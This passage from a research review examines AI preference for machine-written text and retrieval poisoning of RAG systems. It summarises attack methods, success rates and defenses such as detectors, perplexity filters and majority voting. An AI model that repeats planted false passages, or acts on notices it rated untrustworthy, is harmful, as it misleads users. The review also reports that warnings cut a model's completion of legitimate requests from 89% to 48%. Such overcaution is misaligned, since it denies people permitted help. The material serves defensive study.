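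Dolezal and colleagues found some evidence of this narrowing on the real web. Pages that a detector classified as AI-generated or AI-assisted were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other pages were, though similarity was low in both groups (0.070 and 0.053). Average similarity was also higher in months with more machine text. Subject matter may explain part of the difference between the groups if people use AI more for certain kinds of page, such as marketing.

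On the opposing interpretation, a system that cites correct pages is working, whoever wrote them. Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* (2026) argues that someone who asks an everyday question, such as what time a store closes, wants the right answer and gains nothing from variety. The synthetic articles in the experiment by Yu and colleagues were better sources than the real pages by the measure that matters most to such a user. In a separate test, the reader model almost never cited articles that the researchers had falsified.

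Field data give this view some support. Dolezal and colleagues found no significant link between the amount of machine text and the rate of false statements, although about three quarters of the US adults they surveyed believed they were seeing more false information. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) reports that the sites Google's AI answers cited were more credible than those on the first page of results for the same search. About 30% of the cited sites didn't appear on that first page, so the AI answers weren't simply repeating Google's ranking.

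The second interpretation is the stronger one for settled facts, which the experiments mostly tested, but it is weaker for facts that change. Much of the synthetic articles' accuracy came from the real pages they merged, and a model can't merge a report that nobody has written. No simulation described here tested whether accuracy lasts by removing the human pages and then introducing new facts. Questions such as which restaurant is best have no single correct answer, and a system that draws on a narrow set of opinions answers them worse, even if every statement it makes is true.

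### What it costs to write without a model

Fewer people may write original pages if they can no longer earn money from them. *User First Intelligence* cites a finding that people clicked a link inside an AI summary in only 1% of visits to pages with such a summary. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, at least half of the cited pages carried display ads, which earn money only when someone visits. Losing visits affects both human-written and machine-written pages, but machine-written pages cost much less to replace.

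Laurito and colleagues found that models usually choose machine-written product descriptions over human ones. If AI assistants select what people buy or read, sellers who write without a model's help may lose business. They would then have to pay for that help to get noticed, and those who can't afford a good model would fall behind.

Graphite found that people had written 82% of the articles that ChatGPT and Perplexity cited in search, even though about half of new articles were machine-written. That weakens the claim that human writers already need AI help, but the comparison doesn't control for the website. Human articles may be cited more because they appear on established sites, and a model's rewrite of the same article on the same site might be cited even more often.

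Another reply is that much of the advantage seems to come from directness and completeness, which a person can provide for free. Free chatbots can also do a basic rewrite, so help may cost little. Dolezal and colleagues add that AI assistance could let people who aren't native speakers participate more fully in online discussion. These replies work better for web search than for uses such as hiring. In the résumé study by Xu and colleagues, models preferred résumés they had written themselves even when the content was equally good. An applicant would then need help from the same model the employer uses, and might not know which one that is.

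If most writers use models, writing will probably become somewhat less varied. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, had people write essays with and without a model's suggestions. Those who used InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback, wrote essays that were more alike. Nearly all of the effect came from the model's text, and the sentences people wrote themselves were as varied as in essays written without a model.

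Writers can also take a model's opinions and express them in their own words. Druck and Smith give the example of someone who asks ChatGPT for the best movies of all time and then writes the article themselves. The list would still come from the model, but no AI detector would flag the page.

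## What the preference gives attackers, and what defenders can do

A poison passage is a false passage that someone plants in a collection so that a system retrieves and repeats it. An attacker might edit a Wikipedia article, publish a fake news story or slip a file into a company's document store. According to *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), the retriever must pick the passage for the attacker's chosen question, and the reader model must then give the attacker's chosen answer, for the attack to succeed.

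An attacker can use a language model to easily produce fluent false passages, each tailored to a question. If retrievers or readers also favor text because a machine wrote it, the attacker gets a further advantage that a human forger wouldn't have. The published attacks seem to succeed mainly because the passages are easy to produce and closely match the questions, and few studies test whether machine authorship also helps.

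### Getting a false passage retrieved

*On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* (Pan et al., 2023) measured the damage from a small amount of false text. GPT-3.5 wrote one document of each of four kinds for each of 1,500 questions from Natural Questions and 1,534 about COVID-19 news. Pan and colleagues added each kind separately to collections of 21 million and 3.3 million passages, where it made up about 0.1% of the total or less. The table gives the share of questions that a GPT-3.5 reader then answered correctly.

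| Added text | Natural Questions, neural retriever | Natural Questions, BM25 | COVID-19 news, neural retriever | COVID-19 news, BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1% | 28.2% | 20.5% | 32.6% |
| Honest attempts to answer the question | 35.1% | 28.3% | 16.8% | 19.8% |
| Articles supporting a chosen false answer | 30.1% | 22.6% | 13.8% | 13.4% |
| Human articles with the false answer edited in | 27.3% | 19.2% | 15.4% | 24.7% |
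| The false answer restated several times | 23.7% | 3.5% | 9.3% | 8.6% |

Crude repetition did the most damage in every column, although people can spot it more easily than a fluent article. The damage was greatest with BM25, which matches words, so closely resembling the question was evidently enough to get a false passage retrieved.

The human articles with small edits are the closest here to human-written poison. On Natural Questions they did slightly more harm than the fully machine-written articles, even though GPT-3.5 had written the machine-written articles it was reading. On COVID-19 news the machine-written articles did more harm, especially with BM25. The amount of text may explain the reversal. The edited articles filled about 2,300 passages on Natural Questions, compared with 1,700 for the machine-written ones, but only 2,700 on the news questions, compared with 3,900.

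Source bias could help an attacker a little, but writing a page to answer the question directly usually helps much more.

Generating fake documents was cheap even in 2023. Pan and colleagues estimated that a 200-word document cost $0.01 to $0.04, so one for each of the 1,500 Natural Questions items would have cost at most about $60, far less than hiring human writers.

### Getting the reader to repeat it

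Zou and colleagues planted five false passages per target question in collections of millions of clean ones. Their attack produced the chosen false answer for 97% of target questions from Natural Questions, whose collection held about 2.7 million passages, and for 91% of those from MS MARCO. With a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages, the rate for Natural Questions was still 95%.

The reader normally received only five passages, so poisoned passages could fill the whole prompt. The attack succeeded less often when the reader received more passages than the attacker had planted, and when most of the retrieved passages were clean. The success rate also fell, to between 52% and 72% depending on the question set, when the reader was an agent that ran its own searches.

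The quality of the writing model hardly mattered. GPT-4 wrote the passages in the main experiment, but passages written by four weaker models, including Llama 2 7B, reached 92% to 99% on Natural Questions. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that its attack outperforms earlier ones while using only one poison passage per question.

Fabricated evidence can still mislead recent models. In *The Facade of Truth* (2026), GPT-5 at first recognized 95% to 99.6% of false claims, depending on their difficulty. After it read fabricated evidence refined over five rounds, it recognized 25% to 63%.

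None of these attack studies compared the machine-written passages with human-written ones making the same false claim, so their success rates can't show how much the preference contributes.

### Human and machine versions of a falsehood

*Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of that. It used 49 health questions for which human assessors had already marked web pages as helpful (in line with medical consensus) or harmful (against it). Each reader saw one page and answered the question. The table gives the share of answers that matched the consensus.

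| Page the reader saw | GPT-4.1, general health | GPT-5, general health | GPT-4.1, COVID-19 | GPT-5, COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 81.6% | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| Helpful page by a person | 98.2% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 94.8% |
| Harmful page by a person | 37.7% | 43.4% | 70.3% | 80.2% |
| Machine paraphrase of a harmful page | 62.9% | 57.7% | 83.4% | 85.5% |
| Harmful page a model composed for the question | 4.4% | 2.6% | 19.2% | 31.1% |

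The paraphrases did less harm than the human-written pages for all six readers in the study and both sets of questions, which is the opposite of what a preference for machine text would produce. But the paraphrasing model may have softened some of the false claims, and the two sets of pages don't match one to one. The general-health questions had 229 paraphrases and 175 human-written harmful pages, so part of the gap could come from a different mix of questions.

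The pages that a model composed for the question were far more harmful than either. On general health questions, GPT-5 answered 82% correctly with no page and under 3% after reading one of these. Amirshahi and colleagues attribute the harm to the pages' fluent phrasing and broad coverage, since the model didn't have to follow an existing page. No one wrote equivalent pages by hand, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of fitting the question from the effect of machine authorship. But given how the paraphrases performed, fit and one-sidedness are the likelier causes.

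An older study suggests the opposite. Chen and Shu (2023), in *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?*, asked GPT-4 to label political news items as factual or not. It caught 49% of the false items that people had written, 42% of ChatGPT's paraphrases of them, 35% of versions rewritten to be more convincing and 22% of articles expanded from their opening sentences. Ten human evaluators caught 41%, 38%, 24% and 21%, respectively. On celebrity gossip, GPT-4 caught only about 4% to 5% of any version.

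So the same falsehood can look more credible in machine prose, at least to a model that judges it in isolation. A model won't necessarily repeat it more often when answering a question, because models' ratings of passages predicted their answers poorly in the experiment by Wan and colleagues. Chen and Shu also counted only false items, so a detector that calls smooth prose factual more often, true or not, would produce the same drop.

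In *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026), models rated genuine information only 0.4 to 0.6 points above generated narratives on a seven-point scale, but 2.1 to 2.4 points above archived false claims. This is not evidence that models prefer machine-written sources. Annotators who checked 150 of the generated narratives judged 114 true and found none verifiably false, so a small gap is roughly what a good judge should show.

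The style of falsehood that misleads a model most depends on the task. In *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?* (2025), formal, objective text misled models more when the task was to match a fact, and narrative, subjective text misled them more when the task required reasoning. People can write in both styles, and they can also mislead a system without trying to. In *Worse than Zero-shot?*, every system tested did worse with potentially misleading Reddit discussions in its collection than with no retrieval at all.

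### When false pages mostly failed

The most reassuring evidence comes from Yu and colleagues, who repeated their 20-round simulation but had GPT-5-nano write clickbait articles with wrong names and numbers.

| Search method | False articles' share of the collection | Share of the top ten | Share of citations | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% |
| BM25 | 33% | 14.0% | 0% | 67.9% |
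| BM25 | 50% | 24.3% | 0.1% | 66.8% |
| BM25 | 67% | 19.0% | 0.5% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 67% | 0.1% | 0% | 67.9% |

The paper says that 19% to 24% of the abusive documents reached the top ten under BM25, but those figures are the share of top-ten places that the documents filled. In the last round they held about two of the ten places, so only about 10% of the 20 false articles reached the top ten. A random ranking would have given them 67% of the places. Even BM25, which matches words, generally ranked them below the real pages, and GPT-5-nano kept almost all of them out of the top ten.

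The reader was even more selective. False articles made up 19% of what it read in the last BM25 round but 0.5% of what it cited. The same model had written those articles, so if machine authorship or self-authorship gave a strong advantage by itself, it should have shown up here. Citations may miss some influence, since a reader can use a claim without citing the page. Accuracy fell by 2.6 points, though with 1,000 questions that could be chance.

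These results probably differ from the poisoning results for several reasons. Zou and colleagues aimed each passage at one question and one false answer, while the clickbait articles were not written to produce any particular answer. Zou and colleagues' five passages for a question all supported the same error, whereas the clickbait articles were falsified separately and probably contradicted one another. The judging model still rated 38% of the clickbait articles correct, compared with 52% of the real pages.

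The attacks also faced different competition. The clickbait had to beat ten pages that Google already ranked highly, while the poison passages in *PoisonedRAG* could take all five places in the prompt. Amirshahi and colleagues likewise found that reader models stayed robust when the pool included helpful pages as well as harmful ones.

Language-model rankers are not a proven defense against a determined attacker. Yu and colleagues say they simulated generic content rather than expert manipulation. The composed health pages came from earlier work by Bigdeli and colleagues. According to Amirshahi and colleagues, that work showed that such pages can routinely outrank helpful ones after reranking. In *Exploring LLM biases to manipulate AI search overview* (2026), one of three attempts to get poisoned text into an AI search overview worked. In that case, the overview cited a result for replacement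 watch bands that contained an invented and harmful selling point.

### Filtering out machine-written pages

If attackers write with language models, defenders can try to detect machine-written text and discard it. Pan and colleagues trained a detector and measured its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random machine-written passage above a random human one. Guessing gives 50%. The detector reached 91% to 99.8% when its training passages came from the same source as the test passages, but only 51% to 65% when they came from other machine-written encyclopedia text. Commercial detectors have since become much better, although they still seem to miss many machine-written pages on the live web.

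Better detection of machine-written text wouldn't solve the main problem, which is that most machine-written pages are harmless. If a collection of 1,000,000 pages included 400,000 machine-written ones, 1,000 of them poisoned, filtering with a perfect detector would remove the 1,000 poisoned pages along with 399,000 harmless ones.

A more realistic detector might catch 70% of machine-written pages and wrongly flag 1.5% of human ones. It would discard 280,000 machine-written pages and 9,000 human ones. If it caught poisoned pages at the same rate as other machine-written pages, 300 poisoned pages would stay in the collection. An attacker could lower the catch rate further by editing a human article, the kind of text that Pan and colleagues' detector was worst at identifying.

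The harmless machine-written pages are also useful. In the earlier simulation by Yu and colleagues, the machine-written articles were correct more often than the real pages, so discarding them would have removed many of the best sources.

Perplexity filters do no better. Zou and colleagues looked for poison passages with unusually high perplexity, a sign of garbled text, and found that any threshold that caught most of the poison also flagged a large share of the clean passages. Most of the poison was ordinary prose written by GPT-4, so its perplexity wasn't unusually high. A filter for machine text would have to flag low perplexity instead, but human and machine writing overlap there, so it would flag some human writing too. Running both filters would penalize a lot of honest writing that is very plain or very unusual. Yu and colleagues propose checking pages before they enter the index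 and flagging those that are fluent but cite few sources. This is a more specific target, but they didn't test it.

### Repairing the retriever, the passages and the labels

Debiased retrieval would remove whatever advantage a retriever's preference for machine text gives a poison passage. The passage would still fit the question just as well, and BM25 lost the most accuracy to repetition even though it had no consistent preference for machine prose. Huang and colleagues also mention training language models so that retrievers don't favor their passages, but an attacker can use a model without that training.

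Keeping passages whole should help true pages more directly, because Tan and colleagues found that the preference for generated text shrank when they cut that text short. But false pages also benefit from being whole. Doing so would mostly remove the disadvantage that the retrieval system creates for human articles by cutting them, and none of the poisoning studies here tested this measure.

Authorship labels could also help attackers. Models cited the right document more often when it was labeled as human-written, so an attacker would want that label on a poisoned page. Labels would help defenders only if someone verified them, and even a verified label wouldn't show whether the page is true.

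A system trained to recognize falsehood can easily end up detecting machine authorship instead. In *RetrieverGuard*, Chen and Zhang (2025) trained a retriever to spot false text using authentic passages by people and deceptive passages by AI. Every false passage in such data is machine-written, so a model can score well by learning style. A fair test would include true machine-written passages and false human-written ones.

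Defenses that ignore authorship look more useful, though none is complete. Pan and colleagues split the retrieved passages into groups, had the reader answer from each group separately and took the most common answer. This recovered about a third to a half of the accuracy lost to the three deliberate kinds of false text. The method needs several readings per question, and it fails when false text reaches most of the groups. Zou and colleagues reworded each question before searching so that the planted passages would match it less closely, but the attack's success rate on Natural Questions fell only from 97% to 87%.

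Warnings can reduce harmful actions, but they can also stop models from carrying out legitimate requests, which accuracy figures may not reflect. When Pan and colleagues warned a model that some passages might be misleading, its accuracy rose slightly for one kind of false text, fell for another and stayed the same for the third. Kanaan and colleagues tested warnings on five newer models that could act on false notices, for example by making a payment. The warning significantly reduced harmful actions in four of them. With Gemini 3.6 Flash, harmful actions fell from 29% to 7% of cases, but the share of legitimate requests it carried out also fell, from 89% to 48%. Without a warning, models often acted on notices they had rated untrustworthy, so a model that recognizes a suspect page may still use it.

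### Authorship as one signal among several

Machine authorship is a weak proxy for dishonesty, but it isn't worthless. How much it should raise suspicion depends on how common it is among poisoned and harmless pages:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{machine-written share of poisoned pages}}{\text{machine-written share of harmless pages}}.$$

In the example above, the odds that a random page is poisoned are 1 to 999. All the poisoned pages are machine-written, and so are 39.9% of the harmless ones, so learning that a page is machine-written multiplies the odds by about 2.5, to 1 to 399. The multiplier is at most 1 divided by the machine-written share of harmless pages. If that share is 24%, near the recent estimate for the web, the limit is about 4. At 80% it would be 1.25, so knowing that a page is machine-written will help defenders less as more honest writers use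 AI.

The factor of 2.5 for machine-written text can matter when combined with stronger evidence. For example, a page's answer might contradict established sources, and its site might have appeared only last week. If each of these signals were 20 times as common among poisoned pages as among harmless ones, and the signals were independent, a page with both would have a 29% chance of being poisoned. Knowing that it was also machine-written would raise the chance to 50%.

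In practice the signals overlap, since new sites also carry more AI text, so the gain would be smaller. It could still justify ranking the page lower or having a person check it. If pages were flagged by authorship alone, that person would have to read about 400 of them to find one that was poisoned.
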